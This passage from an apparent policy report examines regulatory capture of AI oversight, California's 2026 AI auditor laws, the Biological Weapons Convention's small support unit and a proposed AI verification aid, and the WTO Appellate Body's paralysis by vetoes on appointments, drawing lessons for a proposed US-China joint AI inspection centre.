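Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that shut out competitors, which only three discussed. None suggested that companies were trying to shape the structure of oversight bodies. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of pre-building, though there was little structure to shape in early 2024. Some interviewees saw risks in private oversight. One noted that AI auditors attend the same events as the companies they assess, and another suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies.

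The study records what a small, non-random group of experts believed, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture may look very different in international institutions. In later research, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues instead searched news articles published around large global AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and found that AI companies use techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. A summary by the AI Accountability Lab, also titled *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, mentions public officials who own shares in companies they regulate and large donations to political parties.

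This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but journalists report some kinds of influence more than others, and a list of methods does not show how often they succeed. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, for example, benefited companies, and the interviewee's suspicion about standards bodies would make it look worse. But the missing standards also gave legislators a reason to wait. By Carpenter and Moss's test, an accuser would have to show that companies caused the delay.

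### Which pressures are stronger before the tool exists

Independent expertise is scarcest at the start. *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely, and all three are present in AI. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s and said few credible experts were independent of the industry and likely to stay that way. Most of the engineers best able to judge whether an inspector could detect a hidden training run work for the companies that train AI models. If governments waited, some of that knowledge would spread to universities, auditors and public laboratories.

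The founders also set the terms of later debate. Another interviewee thought companies might have the most influence before a draft law exists, because that is when its basic shape is settled. Carpenter and Moss note that once a statute favours an industry, other groups may find it extremely hard to steer its administration away from that industry's interests. The joint centre's consensus requirement would make that harder still, because either government could block changes to a rule its own companies had helped write.

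The inspector itself is the new route to capture. Railroads had to persuade, hire or frighten officials, whereas a company that builds the joint centre's inspector could influence its findings without speaking to any official. If the same company also trained large models, it would know which violations its inspector tended to miss. The bias could also be unintentional, because an inspector trained mainly on one company's records might read those records best and return "unable to tell" more often for competitors. Nobody can yet prove that such a system is neutral, and a new centre would have no earlier inspections to check a suspicious result against.

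Other pressures are weaker at the start. A new body has no former staff working in industry. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much movement between government and companies mattered in 2024, but several expected more of it once rules took effect, and one said that whoever wrote the first rules would be in great demand. If Olney was right to predict that regulators drift towards the industry as they age, the centre would be least at risk of capture in its early years, although founding it early would also give the drift longer to develop.

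Rivalry between the two governments would also make the joint centre harder for one country's companies to capture than their own national regulator. In Stigler's account, an industry gets its way more easily when nobody has a strong reason to organise against it. He found that American states with many farm animals were slower to license veterinarians, whose customers, the livestock farmers, had an obvious reason to resist higher fees. Beijing would have an even stronger reason to expose an inspector that favoured American data centres, and it would hold half the votes.

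That protection fails when the two sides want the same thing. Leading developers in both countries might prefer a lax inspector, or paperwork that smaller competitors could not afford, and both governments might agree. People elsewhere would share the risks of a dangerous training run but have no vote.

### California's auditors

California has tried to create independent overseers before auditing methods are settled. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405. Both cover audits of whether a company's controls and processes for an AI system comply with state law.

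Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct AI audits. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the independence rules. Auditors may not take a job if any financial, business, employment or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past twelve months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

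Senate Bill 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates "independent verification organizations". Neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit can help them limit their liability for harm. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing the verification organisations inside the offices of leading AI companies.

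The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, objecting that California would create its own auditing and standards regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This is close to the general case against building bodies early, although the alliance was worried about fragmentation, not capture. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registry bill, said that industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

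OpenAI supported both laws. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had offered two explanations for such support. Some companies may sincerely put public safety first. Large ones may also want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend money to catch up. OpenAI's support fits both. The alliance's opposition is no easier to interpret, since software companies might oppose the laws for being badly timed or for being inconvenient. Carpenter and Moss would not accept either motive as proof.

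The independence rules address the most familiar conflicts of interest but do less about the incentives of the market that the laws create. Because audits are voluntary, a developer decides whether to commission one. If a favourable report reduces its liability, it has a reason to look for a lenient auditor, and auditors have a reason to become known as lenient. The audits also depend on outside standards, because each auditor must file an operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that companies are better placed than others to help write standards, so an auditor with no ties to a developer could still apply a test that developers had largely written.

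### Whether waiting is safer

Companies keep setting industry practice while governments wait. Several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that voluntary measures, such as Anthropic's 2023 policy on matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, were already setting the agenda for regulation. Another interviewee recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing adverts by race. Officials did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply the old rules online, sometimes for as long as ten years. The interviewee said that each year without enforcement made the lack of protection seem more normal, and technology companies built their systems accordingly.

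Capture can therefore also result in having no regulator. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture gives supporters of early building a reasonable argument, because a weakly captured body is by definition better than none.

The argument is less reliable for a body whose main job is to assure governments that others are complying. A food regulator that is too friendly to industry but stops half of all contaminated shipments still protects people. But if the joint centre's inspector wrongly reports that Chinese data centres are within the limit, Washington may hold back its own developers while its rival pulls ahead. Even a modest bias could leave the misled government worse off than if it had no inspector and stayed suspicious. Both governments would need to keep checking by other means, at least until the inspector had a track record.

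Some critics of central regulators would rather spread the work among several bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies would try to influence a single government regulator, and so would schools, hospitals, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens. But powerful companies can capture scattered bodies too, as Cihon and colleagues concede. If the joint centre were split into separate bodies for chips, data centres and incident reports, a large developer could send staff to all three, while a university laboratory could probably send staff to only one. Private auditors who compete for developers' business are also tempted to be lenient.

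Dispersal also does not reduce the shortage of people who understand the technology and do not depend on the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding from outside industry. Recruiting and training these people takes years and does not require a finished inspector, so it is one of the better reasons to start early. But the two governments would have to pay them every year while the joint centre had nothing to inspect.

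## Why do some bodies become hollow, and what does the Biological Weapons Convention show?

Few finance ministries like paying specialists who have nothing to inspect. If governments cut this funding or never approve it, the body is left hollow. The Biological Weapons Convention is a good case for studying why this happens. Its members have had more than fifty years to equip it for enforcement, but so far they have given it only an office with four authorised posts.

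### A ban without inspectors

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons, and 189 states now belong to it, according to a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025). Members promise never to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons, but the negotiators created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

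The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official texts of the Biological Weapons Convention. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian drug laboratories, to hide a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak, but the convention had no inspectors to send, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed any inquiry by the Security Council. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, traced the leak to the plant by showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it.

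From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol to add verification to the convention. It would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits, with a new organisation to run the system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. The talks required consensus, so they ended. According to *What's Next?*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), members largely pushed verification aside from then until 2022.

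### Three people in Geneva

By 2006 the convention's members had gone ten years without a successful review, and their ambitions had shrunk. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recorded at the time that they disagreed even about whether a small central office would benefit the convention. *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007) calls the aims of the 2006 conference "deliberately modest".

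The 2006 BWC Review Conference set up an Implementation Support Unit of three full-time staff inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, funded by the members for 2007 to 2011. The staff were to prepare documents for meetings, pass messages between governments, and help recruit new members. They were also to collect the confidence-building measures, which are yearly reports in which members describe their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. The unit's mandate was "limited to the above-mentioned tasks", none of which allows the staff to judge whether a report is true.

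According to South Africa's review conference paper *Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit* (2011), the unit started work in August 2007. Review conferences renewed its mandate in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and added jobs such as running a database that matches requests for assistance with offers. The 2022 conference also added a fourth post, but the BioWeapons Prevention Project (2022) noted that the decision was not specific about the new person's duties. The current mandate runs to 2027.

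Members have made these decisions by consensus as part of a conference's final document, so any one government could have ended the unit at a renewal. None has. Although members disagree about much else, they have been willing to keep the unit, which is small and threatens none of them.

Funding is less dependable than the mandate, because members pay for everything and some pay late. Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017) reported that in March 2017 the British, American and Russian ambassadors wrote jointly to their colleagues that the unit could extend its staff's contracts only until the end of April. Within weeks, enough money arrived to extend the contracts to December. In 2018 members set up a reserve fund, which reduced the problem but did not solve it.

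Most of the convention's budget goes to meetings. The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2010) estimated conference services for 2011 at $1,246,100, including $806,800 for translation and summary records. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's whole budget at $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

### Beside the chemical weapons inspectors

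Around 1970 negotiators separated biological weapons from chemical ones because they could agree to ban biological weapons without verification but could not agree to do the same for chemical weapons. Talks on chemical weapons continued for another two decades and produced a convention, opened for signature in 1993, that created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

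| | BWC Implementation Support Unit | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Body starts work | 2007 | 1997 |
| Members of the treaty | 189 | 193 |
| Staff | 3 at founding, 4 authorised since 2022 | Roughly 500 |
| Yearly budget | Part of about $1.4 million for the whole convention | About €80 million |
| Powers | Supports meetings; collects and distributes members' reports | Checks declarations, inspects sites, investigates alleged use |
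| Duration | Ends unless a review conference renews it | Permanent |
| How members decide | By consensus | By two-thirds vote on matters of substance if consensus fails |

Staff numbers on both sides are approximate. The BWC's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five officers and an intern from the unit, so the unit seems to have some help beyond its four posts.

The difference in powers matters more than the difference in size. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants routinely. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a site on another member's territory, which the OPCW's executive council can stop only with a three-quarters majority. No member used that power in the treaty's first 25 years, but the routine work produced results. By 2023, the members that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles had destroyed them all under OPCW supervision, according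 to UNODA, the UN disarmament office.

The OPCW is also an exception to the trade-off that Cihon and colleagues describe, since it has both strong powers and broad membership. That is mildly encouraging for the joint centre, but the OPCW had an important advantage because its inspectors knew what to look for. Chemical weapons stockpiles are bulky, and factories keep accounts of what they buy and sell. A biological laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample and clean its equipment quickly, and much of the same work has a legitimate purpose.

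### Sixty days of talks

In 2022 members agreed to discuss verification again. They created a working group on strengthening the convention, gave it fifteen meeting days a year until 2026, and included compliance and possible legally binding measures in its mandate. According to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, negotiators cut many bolder proposals from the final document on the last day of bargaining.

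The working group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it missed that date. The annual meeting of members in December was scheduled for three days, but delegations closed it on the first day after failing to agree on a programme of work or even on rules of procedure. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reported that about a dozen delegations commented and none openly supported the Russian position that had caused the deadlock.

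Negotiations picked up in 2026. By the end of the August session, the unit calculated that delegations had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because each agreed passage is final only if delegations agree on the whole report, and the unresolved text contained the hardest disputes, which were over trade sanctions, whether the proposed new bodies must decide by consensus, and how much authority the annual meeting should have. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to legally binding measures and objected to letting donors outside the membership, such as the European Union, pay for assistance.

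The draft would create one mechanism to review advances in science and another to organise international assistance. It proposes a further working group on compliance and verification. That is little progress after four years of talks, though it would keep the subject on the agenda. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and they would be back where they stood in 2021.

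The last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, so its outcome was still unknown at the start of that month. Members were then to meet from 14 to 16 December and choose dates for the tenth review conference, which must take place no later than 2027. The conference will decide what to do with the group's report and whether to renew the unit. The group's chair warned that measures that only start a new process in 2027 might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to be carried out.

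### What four people could do with an AI inspector

At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump said that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", although the convention had no one to use such a system. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* found few public details of the plan and considered what such a system could do under the existing treaty.

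Its answer is a reading assistant, software that could go through members' yearly reports in several languages, point out missing sections, and compare the reports with public budgets, patents, scientific papers and purchasing notices. It might notice that a laboratory had suddenly bought equipment for handling highly infectious organisms, or that a productive research group had stopped publishing. A human analyst would check each lead, and a member could then ask about it through the existing consultation procedure. The article proposes a one-year voluntary pilot and says the system should never rule on who is complying.

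Poor data would limit even that. In the unit's 2025 annual report, 113 members had submitted reports, and 74 of them had restricted access to theirs. A tool limited to open sources could therefore read reports from only 39 of the 189 members, about a fifth, and would direct most of its questions at the governments that disclose most. The unit holds the restricted reports too, but under the 2006 decision nobody may circulate them further without the permission of the member that wrote them, and several governments would surely refuse if an American company ran the software. The forms are also dated. According to a speaker in a United Nations transcript from August 2025, members last changed them in 2011, and only slightly.

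A state that cheats would leave the important laboratory out of its report. The decisive evidence in the Sverdlovsk case was ordinary information about where the victims had been and which way the wind blew. Soviet officials controlled that information until their state collapsed, and the secret police had taken the hospital records. An AI system would have needed data that only the Soviet government could supply. It might have spotted other signs of Biopreparat, but nobody can say whether it would have found enough to persuade a skeptical government.

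The unit would also need permission to use the tool. Its mandate covers receiving, compiling and distributing reports. Analysing them for signs of cheating would be a new task that members would have to approve by consensus, so the government with the most to hide could block it.

### Too much weight too soon

If members did agree, the body would then face the danger of what Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study why governments in poor countries often fail to carry out their own policies, called premature load bearing in *Capability Traps?* (2010). Reformers expect an organisation to improve faster than it can and give it tasks beyond its capacity. The strain weakens it further or makes it collapse, as when a patient walks on a broken leg before the bone has healed.

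A customs office illustrates how this happens. Badly paid but mostly honest officers may collect a duty of 10%. If the government raises the duty to 100%, importers can afford large bribes. Some officers accept them, their honest colleagues see that honesty costs them money, and traders learn whom to pay. When the government lowers the duty to 10% again, the bribery continues, so the office collects it less reliably than it did before the increase.

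The support unit has little spare capacity. For the 2022 conference preparations alone, it was asked for eight background documents, and at the August 2026 session it had to help supply delegates with five revisions of the draft report in a single week. If an AI system raised five queries a year about each of the 189 members, and each query took two days of staff time to check and follow up, the unit would face 945 queries and 1,890 days of work, enough to occupy eight or nine people full time. Four people could cope only by ignoring most of the queries or passing on the software's output unchecked, and either would soon lead members to disregard the system.

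The unit's greater weakness is political. A government embarrassed by a query can refuse to renew the unit's mandate at the next review conference, so staff have a reason to soften or drop the queries that matter most. If they send them anyway, the members may lose an office that does its present work reasonably well, including collecting the reports that the AI system would depend on.

Delegates have noticed the danger of creating hollow bodies. In December 2024 the working group's chair urged them to talk to their finance ministries before creating new mechanisms, because without adequate resources "we will be setting the mechanisms up for failure", according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *End of the first week* (2024). At that session the United States, under the previous administration, suggested a lean organisation costing about half as much as the OPCW. A later estimate put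 the cost of the first phase of strengthening the convention at two to three times the present budget, which is small.

The idea of premature load bearing comes from studies of schools, courts and ministries. Nobody seems to have tested it on treaty secretariats, whose few employees are usually well-qualified international officials, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In later work, the same three scholars recommend starting with small, real problems and widening the task as the organisation succeeds. The unit could start by using AI to translate reports and find missing pages, which would help members immediately without accusing anyone.

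The joint centre's founders could make a more dangerous version of the same mistake. If they asked a new AI inspector to certify American and Chinese data centres in its first year, every false alarm would become a diplomatic incident. Staff would learn that "unable to tell" was the safest answer, and the centre would keep issuing reports that were meaningless. Testing the inspector alongside human inspectors first would avoid most of this, provided that neither government announced during the trial that the centre was already verifying compliance.

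### Was founding early the cause?

The convention's Implementation Support Unit is poor evidence against building early, because members created it in 2006, 34 years after the treaty opened for signature. By then the OPCW had been inspecting chemical plants for nine years, so members knew what a working inspectorate looked like and chose a support unit instead. The unit also doesn't quite fit the definition of a hollow body, because it does its job of supporting meetings and handling paperwork. The convention's membership has grown from 155 states in 2006 to 189, though nobody can say how much of that growth the unit caused. The convention itself is hollow, because it bans a whole class of weapons but gives nobody the job of checking compliance.

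Critics of pre-building can make a better argument by comparing the treaty with the one on chemical weapons, where waiting produced a stronger body. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972, before anyone had an acceptable way to check compliance, and half a century later they still have none. The negotiators on chemical weapons insisted on verification, waited two more decades, and got an inspectorate.

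Other differences could explain the result. Chemical weapons were a proven military threat, so governments cared more about catching cheats, and stockpiles are easier to find than bacterial cultures. The end of the Cold War also made governments more willing to admit foreign inspectors, which gave negotiators of both treaties the same opportunity. The biological negotiators drafted a protocol in the 1990s, but one government, the United States, stopped it. If the only obstacle had been technical, the obvious response would have been to narrow the protocol or test parts of it. Instead, Washington abandoned it, and members mostly avoided the subject for two decades.

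The American objection was partly technical, since a weak inspection system might falsely reassure members. A better tool might therefore have changed some minds in 2001. But it would not have reduced the fear of exposing secrets, which grows as inspectors become more capable. Confidential monitoring of the kind Forethought describes would help with that fear, if it worked.

The weak treaty also has some merit. The BioWeapons Prevention Project argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. Its role is hard to prove, and the Soviet programme flourished under the ban. But without the convention, negotiators would have had no treaty to which they could have attached the 2001 protocol, and there would be no working group now.

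The OPCW's recent history shows that a body with staff, powers and proven methods can also become hollow. For more than a decade its members froze its nominal budget while prices rose, and the OPCW (2025) says the lost purchasing power had left its finances precarious. At 2% inflation, a frozen budget buys about 18% less after ten years. Members agreed to a significant increase for 2024 and 2025.

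The increase did not make them pay on time. In November 2026 the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior-Matter, told the annual conference that about €20 million of that year's contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, had not arrived. She had asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December while it reviewed plans for 2027. This account comes from TASS (2026), the Russian state news agency, which is not a neutral source because Britain accuses Russia of repeatedly using chemical weapons. The sums are plausible, since they imply a budget of about €80 million, close to the €82 million that American delegates quoted in 2024. TASS did not name the members in arrears.

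The OPCW still had plenty of work when its money ran short. In an October statement to its executive council, published by the FCDO, Britain welcomed the destruction in August of 42 munitions left from the Assad government's chemical weapons programme in Syria and said that much remained to be done there. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years' dues, so a government can withhold a lot of money before it faces that penalty.

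The joint centre would be more vulnerable to payment delays than either body, because its two members would contribute equally and a late payment by one would hold up half its income. A government that wanted to avoid inspections could put off its payment until the next financial year and blame its legislature, without denouncing the agreement or disputing a finding. Founders could guard against this by collecting several years of funding in advance, which would be easiest soon after signing, while enthusiasm was high and inspectors had not yet found anything.

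## What does the collapse of the WTO Appellate Body show?

A government can also stop a body's work by keeping its posts empty. Since 2017 the United States has blocked every appointment to the WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals in trade disputes between governments. The Appellate Body had plenty of cases, and most WTO members still want it back.

### How an appeal worked

Until the WTO replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1995, a single government, even the one that had lost, could block a ruling. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, a report for the US Congress, explain that negotiators wanted to end these vetoes and speed up decisions. They made rulings almost impossible to block and created the Appellate Body to correct mistakes by the panels that first hear each case.

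The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out the procedure. A government that thinks another has broken trade rules first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can request a panel, normally of three people. Either side can then appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body had seven members, who served for four years and could serve a second term. Three of them heard each appeal, and they normally had 60 days to rule, with a limit of 90.

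A committee of all WTO members, the Dispute Settlement Body, oversees the process. It works by consensus, but for most steps the negotiators reversed the usual rule, so the committee goes ahead unless every member present agrees to stop. A ruling therefore takes effect unless even the government that won the case agrees to block it.

| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | One objection at the first request; at the next meeting, only agreement by every member present |
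| Choosing the panel's members | Nothing for long: after 20 days either side can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them |
| Adopting a panel's ruling | Agreement by every member present, or an appeal |
| Appointing a member of the Appellate Body | One objection |
| Adopting a ruling by the Appellate Body | Agreement by every member present |

The negotiators removed members' veto over rulings but kept it for appointments to the Appellate Body. They wrote that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", without giving anyone the power to fill them if the committee could not agree. They also barred the committee from adopting a panel's ruling until any appeal was complete. This was reasonable while the Appellate Body could hear appeals, but once it could not, a government could block a ruling by appealing it.

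### How the United States emptied it

American governments had used the veto before. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had nominated. It opposed a Kenyan candidate in 2014, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, objecting to "abstract discussions" in his opinions. But it later let the committee fill the vacancies.

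The first Trump administration objected to everyone proposed for the WTO Appellate Body. One member's term ended in June 2017 and another's in December, and nobody replaced them or those who left afterwards. By late 2019 only three members remained, the minimum needed to hear a case. Two of their terms ended that December, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020). From 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body could no longer decide appeals. It has had no members since November 2020, according to *Tarifaço*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco.

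Because members serve four-year terms, a government that objects to every appointment can empty the tribunal within four years. It doesn't have to win a vote, propose an alternative or leave the WTO. The Biden administration kept blocking appointments and said any change would depend on reform talks.

### The American complaints

The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body exceeded its authority. WTO rules bar both panels and the Appellate Body from adding to members' obligations or reducing their rights. American officials say the Appellate Body did so repeatedly, especially in cases about subsidies and about duties on unfairly cheap imports. They objected, for example, to rulings against "zeroing", a way of calculating those duties that ignores sales at higher prices and so tends to raise the result. They say American negotiators never agreed to give up the method.

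Defenders of the Appellate Body answer that the treaty texts are often vague, so any tribunal applying them has to choose a meaning, and the losing government will feel it has acquired a new obligation. In 2016, all the body's living former members wrote that a government's disagreement with a decision did not necessarily mean the judges had exceeded their mandate.

American officials also accused the judges of deciding questions they did not need to answer to resolve a case. Panama had complained that Argentina discriminated against its financial firms. The Appellate Body found that the panel had wrongly treated those firms as comparable to their competitors. That finding would have been enough to end the discrimination claim, but the Appellate Body went on to interpret other provisions because it thought the appeal had implications for their meaning.

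Under WTO rules, a ruling settles only the dispute in question, but American officials also complain that the Appellate Body treated its earlier decisions as binding on later panels. If it did, an interpretation that one government accepted to end a small case could govern much larger ones. But the same rules give "security and predictability" as a purpose of the system, and traders would have little of either if similar cases were decided differently.

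Two American complaints about the Appellate Body concerned procedure. From 2011 it sometimes exceeded the 90-day limit for appeals without first getting the parties' agreement, and it expected one appeal over Chinese raw materials to take 153 days. The judges blamed complex cases and a staff shortage. Hart and Murrill suspect that the United States minded the lack of consultation more than the delay. The United States was already objecting in 2011, after winning a case about Chinese tyres.

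The Appellate Body also let members finish appeals after their terms had ended, under a procedural rule it had written itself. In May 2018 it ruled on European subsidies to Airbus with the help of a member whose term had expired in June 2017. The United States won that case but still argued that only the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body could extend a term. The statutes of the International Court of Justice and the International Criminal Court let judges finish their cases, but the WTO's negotiators had not addressed the matter. Defenders say that without such a rule, new judges might have had to start appeals again. By blocking replacements, the United States made it harder for the Appellate Body to avoid the practice.

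Some of these complaints have merit, and other governments shared a few of them. The missed deadlines are documented. Overreach is much harder to prove because the two sides disagree about how far judges may go in filling gaps in a treaty. The United States also complained about cases it had won, which suggests that its objections were not only about losing. But none of this explains why the tribunal had to be left empty, when the committee could have quickly written a rule about expired terms if its members had agreed on one.

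### Appeals into the void

On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked, for the 100th time, a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, McLoone (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. By the committee's meeting on 24 November the count had reached 102. Colombia made the proposal on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American delegate repeated that the Appellate Body had created new rights and obligations, pointed to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 that the United States had listed in October, and rejected Colombia's argument that the Appellate Body should work normally while members discuss reform.

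A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a tribunal with no judges. The appeal never ends, so the committee cannot adopt the ruling and the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

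On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time and, at about the same time, appealed to it against a panel's ruling on tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, as reported by Kanth (2026) in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Other governments have also appealed to the non-functioning body. Washington justified its veto as a protest against bad judging, but the veto now also lets any losing government avoid a judgment.

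Governments have brought far fewer WTO disputes since the Appellate Body was paralysed. Members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026, or about eight a year, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and Brazil's latest complaint against the United States is number 646, so governments must have brought roughly 590 in the WTO's first 25 years, or about 24 a year. The decline may have other causes, including governments' greater readiness to impose tariffs unilaterally. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a "frustrating myth" that the system no longer functions, and members still bring cases, but the decline is too large to call business as usual.

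Members that still bring cases get some results, and a ruling can help them bargain even when nobody can enforce it. Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* describes most panel reports as going into the void. But according to WTO figures for the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 disputes, the committee adopted five panel reports that nobody had appealed, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. In November 2026 China and Türkiye again asked the committee to delay adopting a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese vehicles, this time until 17 December, so that they could keep talking.

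It is less useful against a government that doesn't want to bargain. At the same November meeting, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. Brazil can insist on a panel at the next meeting, but if Brazil wins the case, the United States can appeal.

Attempts at reform have stalled. In 2022 members set a 2024 deadline for restoring a working dispute system, and missed it. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, finds no reported progress on dispute settlement since December 2024. Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 spent a day on wider WTO reform with no meaningful outcome. They also failed to renew a ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, which had lasted since 1998 and lapsed on 30 March. By May, 60 members had agreed to keep such a ban among themselves.

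WTO members broadly agree, however, that they want to keep making decisions by consensus. The United States can therefore block a reform of the appointment rule as easily as it blocks an appointment.

### An arbitration clause from 1994

Some members avoided the veto by using Article 25 of the existing rules, which lets governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. The governments choose the procedure and promise to accept the award. They must notify the committee of the award, but it takes effect without a vote and carries the usual enforcement rights.

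In January 2020, six weeks after the Appellate Body lost its quorum, a group of ministers announced at Davos that they would replace appeals with arbitration under Article 25. *Multiparty Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 16 founding participants, including China, Brazil and the European Union. They notified the WTO of the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement on 30 April, according to the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020). Participants promise not to file appeals against one another that the Appellate Body cannot hear. A losing government can instead take the case to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten.

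The arrangement grew slowly. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in March 2026, or 61 WTO members counting the EU's 27 states separately. Cambodia became the 62nd in September, and The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) puts the group's share of world trade at 60.4%. The United States has not joined.

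By March 2026 the arrangement had resolved two appeals, the first in December 2022. *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO news release copied by EIN Presswire, reports Okonjo-Iweala's argument that the number matters less than the members' promise not to appeal into the void. She may be right, since a government that knows it will face a real appeal has more reason to settle. But two cases in six years are too few to show how the arrangement would handle a ruling that one of its larger members found intolerable. Its members still describe it as temporary.

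The negotiators intended Article 25 for quick arbitration of clearly defined issues, not as a fallback, but they drafted it loosely enough that others could later build an appeals system on it. Its main advantage in 2020 was that countries could use it without US permission.

### Was the Appellate Body founded too early?

The collapse of the Appellate Body is weak evidence that building institutions early is dangerous, because missing tools did not cause it. The founders had almost fifty years of experience with trade disputes under GATT and needed no new technology. They knew which defects they wanted to fix and mostly fixed them. The tribunal then worked for 24 years before it lost its quorum.

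The gaps in the Appellate Body's founding rules still give some support to critics of building AI coordination bodies early. The founders didn't say what should happen to an appeal when a judge's term ended, or exactly where questions of fact stop and questions of law begin. The judges had to decide, and the United States objected to some of their answers. If experienced trade negotiators left such gaps in a familiar kind of tribunal, the founders of an unfamiliar one would leave more.

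The case is better evidence about the risk of vetoes. The Appellate Body needed its members' repeated consent to keep running, and a single government could withhold it with little consequence for itself. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has survived under a similar rule, but a veto is a much greater threat to a body that can rule against its members.

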